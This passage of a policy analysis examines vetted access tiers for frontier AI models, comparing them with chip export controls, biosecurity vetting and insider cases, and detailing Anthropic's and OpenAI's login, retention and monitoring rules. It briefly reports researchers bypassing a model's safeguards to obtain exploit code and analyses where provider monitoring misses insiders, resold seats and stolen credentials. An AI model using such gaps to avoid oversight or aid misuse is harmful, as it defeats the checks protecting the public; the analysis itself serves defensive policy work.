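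I find the defence persuasive, provided inspections replace the paperwork. The audit gives me little confidence in those inspections, because the bureau left checks in China undone or unfinished in the years before it revoked the exemption.

The safety of an AI access tier also depends on what the provider notices after it approves an organisation. Revocation works better for AI access than for exported goods, because a factory that loses its approved status can keep running the machines it has already installed.

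### How many chips have gone missing

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, a plausible range, then drew random values from those ranges many times and calculated the totals. CNAS based the ranges on known cases where it could.

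They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims about stock implied around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is near the median estimate. The researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated how much computing power was smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Newer chips count for more than one H100 each, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 140,000. It also doesn't independently confirm CNAS's estimate, because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method and some of its ranges.

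The publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% is detected, partly because the rate for tax evasion is similar. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 25% would imply a total of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, while a rate of 80% would imply 375,000. After discounting for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, Epoch AI gets a median of about 530,000 from these cases. Its separate estimate from the resale market is about 700,000, and combining the two gives the overall median of 660,000. That median is misleading without its range, which reflects the uncertainty in the estimate.

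The prosecutions provide firmer evidence, but of much less smuggling. The Super Micro indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of servers were diverted, but it explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips. It also lists three smaller US cases: Hao Global, with 1,776 chips believed to have reached China according to a plea deal; ALX Solutions, with about 1,600; and Janford Realtor, with 400. The Super Micro case involves more than 20 times as many chips as the other three combined. As with the long leaks discussed earlier, an estimate of smuggling made before that one case came to light would have been very different.

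Singapore has its own case, in which the authorities arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

US officials have also penalised manufacturers for their own exports. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million in July 2025, and Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million in February 2026. Both had supplied companies on a US list of restricted buyers. More cases are probably on the way, because they take a long time to resolve. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases it opened on exports to Russia and Belarus during the two years the inspector general audited.

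### What Nvidia could see

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

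Both statements could be true, because a seller can follow the rules for each sale and still supply smugglers if the rules require checks on only the first buyer.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips, has faced questions about whether some of them went to China. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

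Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation.

Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who, according to US officials, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Whatever the inquiries conclude, a supplier should keep anyone with a personal tie to a customer away from decisions about cutting that customer off. The leak inquiry at Trenchant had a more direct conflict of interest, because the man overseeing it was the thief.

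### When Washington treated a model as an export

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to the use of two AI models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9. Three days later, the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees.

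This follows an old US rule under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that companies would have to look beyond people who log in directly, because an internal tool or automated agent may send a foreign employee's request to the model without anyone choosing to.

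Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This was also true of its vetted product, Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organisations had access, but that Friday evening it apparently didn't know enough about the individual users to separate Americans from non-Americans.

Anthropic says the trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic, weaker public models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and the government's letter contained no details to compare with its account. But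 Anthropic named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls, and access to both models returned the next day. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. DW reported that OpenAI had been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

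When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of the models' "diversion risks" in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The term is usually applied to goods such as chips and missiles, and it fits this episode badly. By Anthropic's account, no approved customer had passed anything on. The weakness was in the public model, and any customer of any nationality could have exploited it.

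Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse access. The spies in Herbig's study were Americans, so an order restricting foreigners would not have denied them access. This order did lock out Anthropic's own foreign staff and its partners abroad.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

A chip usually sends no data to its maker after it ships, so Nvidia had to send people to Megaspeed's data centres to count the chips there. CNAS wants chip designers to add software that would let an owner prove a chip is not in China, and wants the government to make regular proof a condition of importing chips. A hosted model needs no such system, because every request passes through the provider's servers.

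The provider cannot see who ultimately uses a model's answer. A tester can copy an exploit into a message and send it anywhere, without a freight company, customs form or warehouse. Chip smugglers have to move thousands of heavy servers and find buyers for them, and most known cases were discovered because of that bulk. A single exploit leaves much less to find, so the detection rates that Epoch AI assumes for chips are probably too high for model outputs.

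Renting out chips is a closer parallel to the misuse of verified AI access than smuggling them is. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained at a hearing that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Epoch AI notes that current export controls generally permit this, subject to limits on the purpose and the customer. An inspector would find every chip at its declared location. Similarly, if an approved firm rented out an AI account, counting the firm's seats would not reveal that an outsider was using one.

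In June 2026, the rules were stricter for models than for chips. A Chinese company could often legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but a Canadian engineer in San Francisco could not legally use Fable 5.

The percentages from end-use checks should not be used directly in estimates for AI tiers, because the goods, the buyers and the way officials choose cases are too different. The reasons behind the bad results are more useful. Refusal to cooperate was the State Department's most frequent finding, and Megaspeed's reluctance to have its chips examined was one of the warnings Nvidia had.

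An AI provider can ask a security firm to show that a client authorised a particular test, and can suspend the user's access until the firm answers. An honest firm would lose a few hours' work. If a buyer doesn't answer an export officer's questions, the officer can put the buyer on a list, but the buyer already has the goods.

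## Is the insider problem different for biology?

A person who wants to cause harm with biology has to do laboratory work, which takes time and gives other people a chance to notice. A hacker may be able to use an exploit minutes after a model writes it. But lab work is a much weaker obstacle for an insider at an approved research institution, who already has access to a laboratory and ordinary reasons to be there. The FBI concluded that such an insider sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

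### Who gets the biology models

One of OpenAI's two main routes for biologists, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, offers vetted organisations the company's mainline models for biological work. Applicants must show who they are, that they are authorised to act for their organisation, and that the research fits the organisation's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

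The other route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers in April (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). Only US companies and institutions qualified then, and they had to limit access to approved users in secure, managed environments (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*). In September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide (OpenAI, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, 2026).

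| Route | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology research purpose | Mainline models for the approved work |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business agreement | Everyday science, such as analysing data and planning experiments |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Research | The same, after a further review | Frontier biology, with the newest model for a limited set of organisations |
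| Anthropic: Mythos models for life sciences | Life sciences professionals | Research and drug development work that Fable blocks |

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes monitoring as stricter in the Discovery tier than in the Research tier, so the organisations with the most capable models get lighter monitoring. This is sensible because a virologist's normal work would probably trigger constant alerts. But it also means that OpenAI is relying on vetting in place of some monitoring, much as the National Research Council feared agencies would rely on the polygraph.

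Some requests stay off limits even for approved users. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* allows selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. It still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.

Anthropic has been slower to open its strongest models to biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still blocked dual-use work such as virology. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* directs professional biologists to its weaker Opus models for now. The company was building a programme with the US government to give them Mythos-class models, and had just enrolled its first participants.

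A tier for biologists can leave out the most dangerous material more easily than a tier for hackers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 test questions sorted by risk, and proposes that models answer 144 of them for anyone and 149 only for verified researchers. The remaining 249 concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse to answer these even for verified researchers, with a possible exception for specially vetted people who test safeguards.

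Under that scheme, a dishonest researcher with a valid account would still face the refusals that matter most. By contrast, approved testers in the upper tiers of Anthropic's cyber programme can ask for exploits. The scheme's protection is incomplete, because an expert may be able to use what a model provides to work out what it withholds. Marshall and colleagues also warn that people can take advantage of differences between models by asking one a question that another refuses.

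### One lab, one professor

OpenAI's biology terms deal directly with insiders. In the application form, OpenAI asks an organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct and a named person responsible for insider threats. OpenAI also asks about basic controls, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks "where appropriate". The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

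These promises are useful, but an applicant makes them by ticking a box. Acme Reporting Company deceived government auditors even though they visited in person. OpenAI also requires most customers to pay for claims that arise when someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. This liability gives a university a reason to supervise its staff, but it may also make the university hesitate to report a breach.

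University laboratories are a particular problem because students and visitors come and go, and lending a colleague a login may feel like a favour. OpenAI forbids members to share credentials or to give outsiders access through a product or an automated agent, and a lab's approval does not cover the rest of its university. But under the company's academic plan for US universities, the professor who leads the lab, or a designated deputy, both applies for access and controls who in the lab gets it, so a dishonest professor would face few checks by other people.

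Even a careful administrator can leave access open by mistake. In some OpenAI workspaces, a user can hold several roles, and turning GPT-Rosalind off in one role doesn't remove the user's access if another role still allows it. A student who changes projects could therefore keep access without anyone deciding to allow it.

Technical checks can catch some account sharing. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) discusses several for databases of sensitive biological information, and most would also work on AI accounts. A physical security key makes a stolen password less useful, although a researcher can lend the key too. Software can learn how each person types and moves the cursor, which would help reveal a borrowed account, but it needs months of data on every user, and a visiting student may leave before then.

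### How the US vets people who handle pathogens

The United States has vetted individual biologists for more than twenty years. Its select agent programme covers the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous to people, animals and crops. Institutions must register to hold these agents, and each person must pass an FBI security risk assessment before getting access.

The assessment is a search of government records for facts that legally bar someone from access, such as a serious criminal conviction or links to terrorism. Like the automated checks on clearance holders, it misses anything that nobody has recorded, and it does not cover whether a person's research is a good idea.

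Since 2012 the rules have also required institutions that hold the highest-risk agents to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards. Much of the judgement therefore falls to supervisors and colleagues, who see a researcher every day but may also be friends or depend on that researcher's work.

An AI company's checks resemble the older half of this system. They can establish that an applicant is a real scientist at a real institution, but the company relies on the institution to notice if that scientist later becomes a threat.

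### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had prepared and posted the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

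Ivins was an anthrax expert with legitimate access to the bacteria and the equipment, and he had helped investigators examine material from the letters. If the FBI was right that he sent them, the laboratory work that would have stopped most people was part of his job, and the government had sought the culprit's help with the investigation, much as Trenchant later put Williams in charge of its leak inquiry.

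The FBI's scientific case linked the spores to a flask that Ivins kept. The National Research Council reviewed that work in 2011 and found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the link, but that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The council did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on ordinary detective work, including records of his late nights in the laboratory.

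Even a perfect match would have pointed only to a flask that other scientists could also access. An AI provider's logs are similarly limited because they identify an account but don't show who was using it. Suspecting the wrong person can have serious consequences. Before turning to Ivins, investigators spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the Justice Department later cleared.

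The case prompted calls for a national personnel reliability programme for biologists, like those for people who handle nuclear weapons. Such programmes can include psychological screening and medical reviews, and can require supervisors to report worrying behaviour. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended against a national programme. It found too little evidence that these measures stop insiders to justify the burden on research. It preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage scientists to report concerns about colleagues.

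Two years later, supporters of tougher screening gained a strong argument when a panel of behavioural experts reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from the security clearance for his job. But the panel knew whose records it was reading. As with a strict polygraph, a rule tough enough to exclude Ivins would have excluded many harmless scientists, and it might also have discouraged others from seeking treatment. The NSABB's advice is more convincing as a judgement about prediction than as a reason to let people work alone with dangerous material. An institution can prevent people from working alone without predicting who is a threat.

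### Real scientists with uncertain aims

In September 2026 Anthropic described attempts to use its models for biological research that could have helped create weapons. The people involved appear to have been genuine scientists. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five case studies of researchers whose accounts the company banned.

One user asked for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the proposal involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. But The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* points out that such research can be legitimate and can lead to vaccines.

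Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions partly because it was unsure what they intended, even though it had their requests and knew they had disguised the purpose of their work. It would have learned even less about their intentions from checking their passports and university positions.

Verification would probably have helped in another way, because a proper identity check might have exposed that the scientists had got round Claude's regional restrictions. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), so they aren't direct evidence about people inside a tier. A tier member with bad intentions would have less to hide, because the institution, the job and the general field of research would all be genuine.

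The approved project may be the best available evidence of a user's intent. OpenAI permits only the research that an organisation described in its application, so it can at least compare users' questions with that description. A plant geneticist who starts asking about human viruses would stand out, but a virologist whose approved project is already close to the dangerous topic would not, even though the virologist is better able to use the answers.

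*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats insiders as a distinct risk because they bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. They clearly bypass the first two, but the claim about monitoring goes too far, at least for a model that runs on the provider's servers. The provider still receives every request, although it is difficult to tell which ones are misuse.

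### Whether laboratory work gives time to intervene

A provider can close a biologist's account, but it cannot take back advice the biologist has already received, such as how to fix a failed experiment. There is also usually no equivalent of the patch that a software vendor can issue after an exploit is stolen.

Biology's main compensating advantage is the longer delay between advice and harm. If a provider notices misuse after 20 days, a hacker may already have used the exploit, while a biologist may still be waiting for supplies. An investigator could then visit the laboratory before anyone is hurt. The delay helps only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI's biology terms give the customer 24 hours to report a problem to OpenAI, but they set no deadline for OpenAI to warn the customer.

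Researchers disagree about how much difficulty the physical work adds. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at virology-related laboratory tasks. According to a later analysis, however, researchers exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, and newer models can guide a user accurately through a demanding procedure. In a separate study of computer-based tasks, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

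The trial is weak evidence of safety today. So many participants failed in both groups that it had limited power to detect a benefit, as Marshall and colleagues note, and its models are now well over a year old. It also tested the wrong people for this purpose, because approved users of a biology tier are mostly trained scientists who can already do laboratory work.

Experts have less to learn from a model but can use more of its advice. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. These gains may still be substantial. On one test of specialised laboratory problems, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields averaged 22.1%. A good test score does not show that a model can complete an experiment, and no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

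An insider is also less likely to be noticed when taking the physical steps. Suppose a plot needs five steps outside the model, such as buying equipment or ordering DNA, and each has a one in five chance of alerting somebody. An outsider has a 67% chance of being noticed (1 − 0.8⁵). If three of the steps are routine in an insider's job and attract no attention, the chance falls to 36%. These numbers are invented. The real chances are probably not independent, because a respected scientist's explanation for one odd purchase may also satisfy people about the next.

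DNA synthesis is the step where outside companies have the best chance to intervene. A design is harmless until somebody makes the molecule, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point but describe two weaknesses. Screening has relied heavily on similarity to known hazards, which AI-designed sequences may lack, and laboratories can increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines. An insider at an institution with such a machine may not need to order DNA from a supplier.

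Automation could leave even fewer people in a position to notice misuse. In one set of experiments, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA. A scientist who once needed a technician might manage alone. Institutions can compensate by keeping their own records of what the robots do and having someone outside the research team review those records.

### Restricting the data as well as the model

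An insider may not need a provider's model at all. Many specialised biological tools are open to anyone. Chan and colleagues cite a review of leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Developers sometimes make an open model safer by leaving data about human viruses out of its training. But researchers restored some of the missing ability in one such model, Evo 2, by training it further on that data. Anyone who can take the right data from a laboratory might do the same without a provider monitoring them.

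Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controls on the data. They sort it into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, according to how much it is expected to help an AI model learn dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would be level 0 and stay unrestricted. Level 1 covers general information about a broad class of viruses, and level 4 covers data on changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more harmful. The researchers aim the scheme at newly created data and would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

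Some proposed controls target insiders directly. A database could raise an alarm when a researcher downloads an unusual amount, logs in from an unexpected country or starts copying files a week before leaving a job. This would not require reading the research itself. False alarms would be common at first, because nobody has good records of normal use.

For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments, which some health researchers already use for patient records. Scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results come out. If they train a model on high-hazard data there, the model's weights stay inside too. This would make it much harder to steal files the way Williams did when he copied his employer's exploits onto a portable drive. It would not stop an approved scientist from learning something from the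 results.

Bloomfield and colleagues base the levels on their expectation that laboratory measurements of what a virus does will be especially useful for training dangerous models. That expectation may prove wrong. They acknowledge that some models already predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach works more generally. Much sequence data is already public, and a new access rule would not remove the copies people already have.

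## What do the AI companies' controls stop, and what do they miss?

The controls that Anthropic and OpenAI have published work best against outsiders. They make logins harder to steal and make stolen ones expire sooner, and monitoring has a fair chance of exposing an account that many people share. It is much harder to stop an approved tester who does a job that no client ordered, because the tester's requests look like normal work and the provider cannot see whether the target gave permission.

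### What Anthropic requires in each tier

Anthropic requires more security from members of tiers whose safeguards block fewer requests. The table lists the requirements at the start of December 2026 and the changes due on December 15.

| Requirement | Defense until December 14 | Defense from December 15 | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | No default limit | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
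| Login | Multi-factor | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| API keys | Replaced every seven days | No long-lived keys | Replaced every seven days, or turned off | Replaced every seven days, or turned off |
| Devices | No rule listed | No rule listed | Controlled by the organisation | Managed, with malware protection |
| Outbound network controls | No | No | Yes | Yes |
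| Background checks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review with the US government | No | No | No | Yes |

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A criminal with a convincing fake login page can collect both and use them immediately on the real site. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, prevent this because the key works only with the genuine site.

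API keys are a different weakness because programs store them and they work until someone replaces them. Under the seven-day rule, a key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average. From December 15, Defense members must stop using long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives a short-lived pass, so there is no long-lived credential for malware to copy.

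Anthropic gives inconsistent instructions for keys in the upper tiers. In its application checklist, it asks members to replace their keys at least every seven days, but in its set-up guide for the developer console, it tells them to turn keys off. The second, stricter rule may apply only to the console.

Several other requirements give the recipient organisation more control over its own people. Outbound network controls limit which outside addresses a computer can contact. Single sign-on lets staff reach many services through one login, so the organisation can cut off a departing employee's access to them in one step. On managed devices, the organisation's IT department controls the settings and software. Members of the upper tiers must also use accounts at the organisation's email domain.

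The seat caps are firm, at least on the developer console. Every administrator counts towards them, and an organisation that goes over the limit loses its relaxed safeguards in every workspace until it removes someone. A cap reduces the number of people who might turn dishonest and of logins a thief could steal, but it doesn't restrict what one person can do with a seat. The limit of 75 seats is also generous. Marlow Testing, the invented firm with 30 seats, could double its staff and remain under it.

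A small testing firm without an accreditation can still qualify for the Red Team tier. It needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted report. The one-year rule should discourage people from setting up a company just to apply, but it doesn't protect against an established company that starts misusing its access.

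Applicants to the Specialized tier must show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids, and explain what work the Red Team tier would block. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic vets each member together with the US government. Government agencies may hold information about a firm that Anthropic could not find, but Anthropic's published rules do not describe what officials check.

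Anthropic's newest rules don't fully apply to organisations that were already in its programmes. In October, Anthropic told them that their existing access would continue under their old terms, including the old security requirements. Project Glasswing members are also moving into the Specialized tier without new approval for current models. This is a reasonable courtesy to firms that Anthropic chose itself, but it leaves some of the least restricted access with organisations that joined under earlier rules.

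### What OpenAI puts in the contract

OpenAI checks an applicant's government-issued ID and asks for basic information about the business. On September 1 it began requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts in Daybreak. Its announcement of the rule does not mention logins that an organisation manages.

Even the Albanian version of OpenAI's application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, gives the legal terms in English. The form is undated and calls the programme Trusted Access for Cyber. It does not mention Daybreak Blue or Red, so the wording may be older than those tiers, and OpenAI may have revised it since.

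Under those terms, a customer may give access only to its own personnel, and only to those who need it. It may not share its credentials with outsiders, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the capabilities themselves. A customer that learns of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use must tell OpenAI immediately, whether the case involves a stolen login or an employee using the model for an unapproved purpose.

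The customer is responsible for everything done with its credentials and must indemnify OpenAI, which means paying OpenAI's costs when a third party makes a claim against it. If a Marlow tester used OpenAI's model to break into a hospital chain and the hospitals sued OpenAI, Marlow would have to cover the damages and legal fees. Business contracts usually cap what a customer can owe, but OpenAI has removed its standard cap here. The only exception is for government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause.

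Unlimited liability gives Marlow's owners a strong reason to supervise their testers, but also a reason to hesitate before reporting a breach, since the report could become evidence against the firm. A claim from a hospital chain could also bankrupt a company of 30 people long before anyone was compensated. A large bank could pay, but it would probably have supervised its staff carefully even without unlimited liability.

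The indemnity covers only money owed to third parties because of misuse. If nobody traces the attack to the model, or nobody sues OpenAI, Marlow owes nothing under it.

OpenAI also reserves the right to suspend access without a refund and to demand more documents before restoring it. This may be the most useful term, because it lets the company act on a suspicion it cannot yet prove.

Separate terms for government work bar offensive operations and resale, and let contractors use the access only for the government mission OpenAI approved.

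### What monitoring lets the provider see

Anthropic monitors tier members in two ways. Safeguard classifiers screen each request and answer in real time, although they block less in a tier than usual. Other automated systems look for patterns across many requests, which requires Anthropic to store them for a while. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt or a long espionage campaign.

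By default, Anthropic keeps everything users send to its Mythos and Fable models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days. Some customers have an exemption called zero data retention, under which Anthropic discards this data once the model has answered. A newer arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data in the customer's own cloud account.

| Arrangement | What Anthropic's automated systems see | What Anthropic's staff may read | Usual record |
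|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention | Each request, and patterns over at least 30 days | Flagged conversations | At least 30 days, held by Anthropic or the cloud company |
| Zero data retention | Each request as it passes | Only flagged material that Anthropic has kept | None |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Each request, and patterns over a rolling period | Nothing, if the customer chooses fully automated review | Held by the customer |

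Under standard retention, only a small group of approved reviewers can read stored conversations, generally after an automated system flags one. Anthropic records each viewing in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. A dishonest reviewer could still memorise what they read, but investigators would know from the log who had seen it.

Thirty days is short compared with how long a leak of hacking tools can continue before the company learns of it. Williams had been selling Trenchant's code for 30 months before the FBI warned the company. If a tester makes an exploit in January and someone catches it in an attack in March, Anthropic may well have already deleted the request that produced it. Anthropic can keep the record for up to two years if its systems flagged the session at the time, according to its *API and data retention*, but an exploit that looked like ordinary work would probably have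 raised no flag.

Some customers have longer records of their own. An organisation can use a service called the Compliance API to retrieve transcripts of its staff's sessions in apps such as Claude Code. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default. They would help an honest employer investigate a tester, but Anthropic might have to rely on the employer to check them.

OpenAI has published less detail about Daybreak. In August it listed monitoring among the programme's controls and promised improvements within weeks, but did not say how long it keeps requests or who can read them.

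### The exemptions from data retention

Many companies objected to the 30-day retention rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes banks, healthcare providers and law firms that could not use the models because storing their data with Anthropic would break privacy rules. Storing the data also creates a security risk, because a database of banks' unfixed security flaws is an obvious target for thieves.

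Anthropic therefore lets eligible members of its cyber programme who already had zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2 until the newer arrangement is ready. The exemption covers work on the member organisation's own systems. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models that need extra safeguards, states that classifiers and enforcement still operate under the exemption, and that Anthropic may withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

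Anthropic loses the history of ordinary requests, so a request that is suspicious only when read with the previous fifty will probably pass. Stolen logins also become harder to spot. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that credential theft is difficult to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Anthropic's cyber programme requires human review of flagged material by default, which Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models, doesn't yet support. Anthropic therefore admits only those Bedrock customers who have an exemption from data retention. Customers without the exemption have to wait, even though Anthropic could watch them more closely than the ones it admits. The exempt firms may well be large and careful, but their exemption is not evidence of that.

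Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should restore much of what zero retention removes. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. Its automated systems analyse a rolling period of stored traffic for signs of attack work or stolen credentials, and send any warning to the customer. The customer can choose to hold the data, control the encryption keys and exclude Anthropic's human reviewers. Anthropic's developer documentation lists the arrangement as one it offers, but the help page for the cyber programme describes it as still to come. A phased launch would explain the difference.

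Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to review alerts. This may be an improvement for a big bank, because its security team can check whether a manager authorised a particular test, and a reviewer at Anthropic cannot.

At a small firm, the same design could send the warning to the culprit, such as the Marlow director who rents out a seat. Anthropic could reduce this risk by keeping its own human reviewer for firms too small to have an independent one.

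### Which controls bear on which route

The controls probably protect against theft, resale and insider misuse to very different degrees. This is a judgement based on how each control should work, since neither company has published figures on how many leaks its controls prevent.

| Control | Stolen credentials | Resale | Insider misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Stops fake login pages | Little, since the seller can log in | None |
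| Short-lived keys | Limit how long a stolen key works | Make sharing less convenient | None |
| Managed devices and network controls | Reduce malware and its reach | Some, if the seller doesn't run the devices | Little |
| Background checks | None | May exclude a few people | May exclude a few people |
| Seat caps | Fewer logins to steal | Fewer seats to rent out | Fewer people who might turn |
| Monitoring of patterns | Good chance of detection | Good chance with many buyers | Weak |
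| Contract and liability | Encourage the firm to be careful | Deter owners | Deter owners more than employees |

Credential theft is the best covered of the three. The rules guard against it at several points, and the real user is usually willing to help stop it. But even a hardware key offers limited protection against a thief who copies a session token, because the user has already logged in by then. Keeping malware off the user's computer matters more in that case, and Anthropic lists malware protection only for the Specialized tier.

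The Defense tier has no device rule and no default limit on users, though it includes Mythos 5.2 and admits individuals who may work on a home computer. Anthropic would presumably answer that this tier keeps more of its safeguards, so a stolen account is less useful. That is fair, but the safeguards offer limited protection because the tier lets users check whether a flaw is real, which can be close to exploiting it.

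Resale is harder to prevent than theft because the person who should protect the account is the one selling access to it. A seller can use the hardware key whenever the service requires it. Monitoring helps most, because activity on a rented account tends to look like several people using it at once. The contract also helps if the seller owns the firm, since the owner could lose the whole business under unlimited liability. An employee who privately rents out a seat has signed no such contract and mainly risks losing their job, unless the buyers commit a crime.

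Almost none of the controls in the table do much to stop insider misuse. Background checks can reveal past trouble, but the record of security clearances gives little reason to think they can predict who will leak. The tester has a real login, a company laptop and a job that requires exploits, so their access looks legitimate.

Recording requests may still deter some people, but only if they believe someone would check the records. A tester who knows that the company can connect an exploit to a named account takes a bigger risk than Williams did when he copied files from a network whose logs he could see.

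### The permission that the provider cannot see

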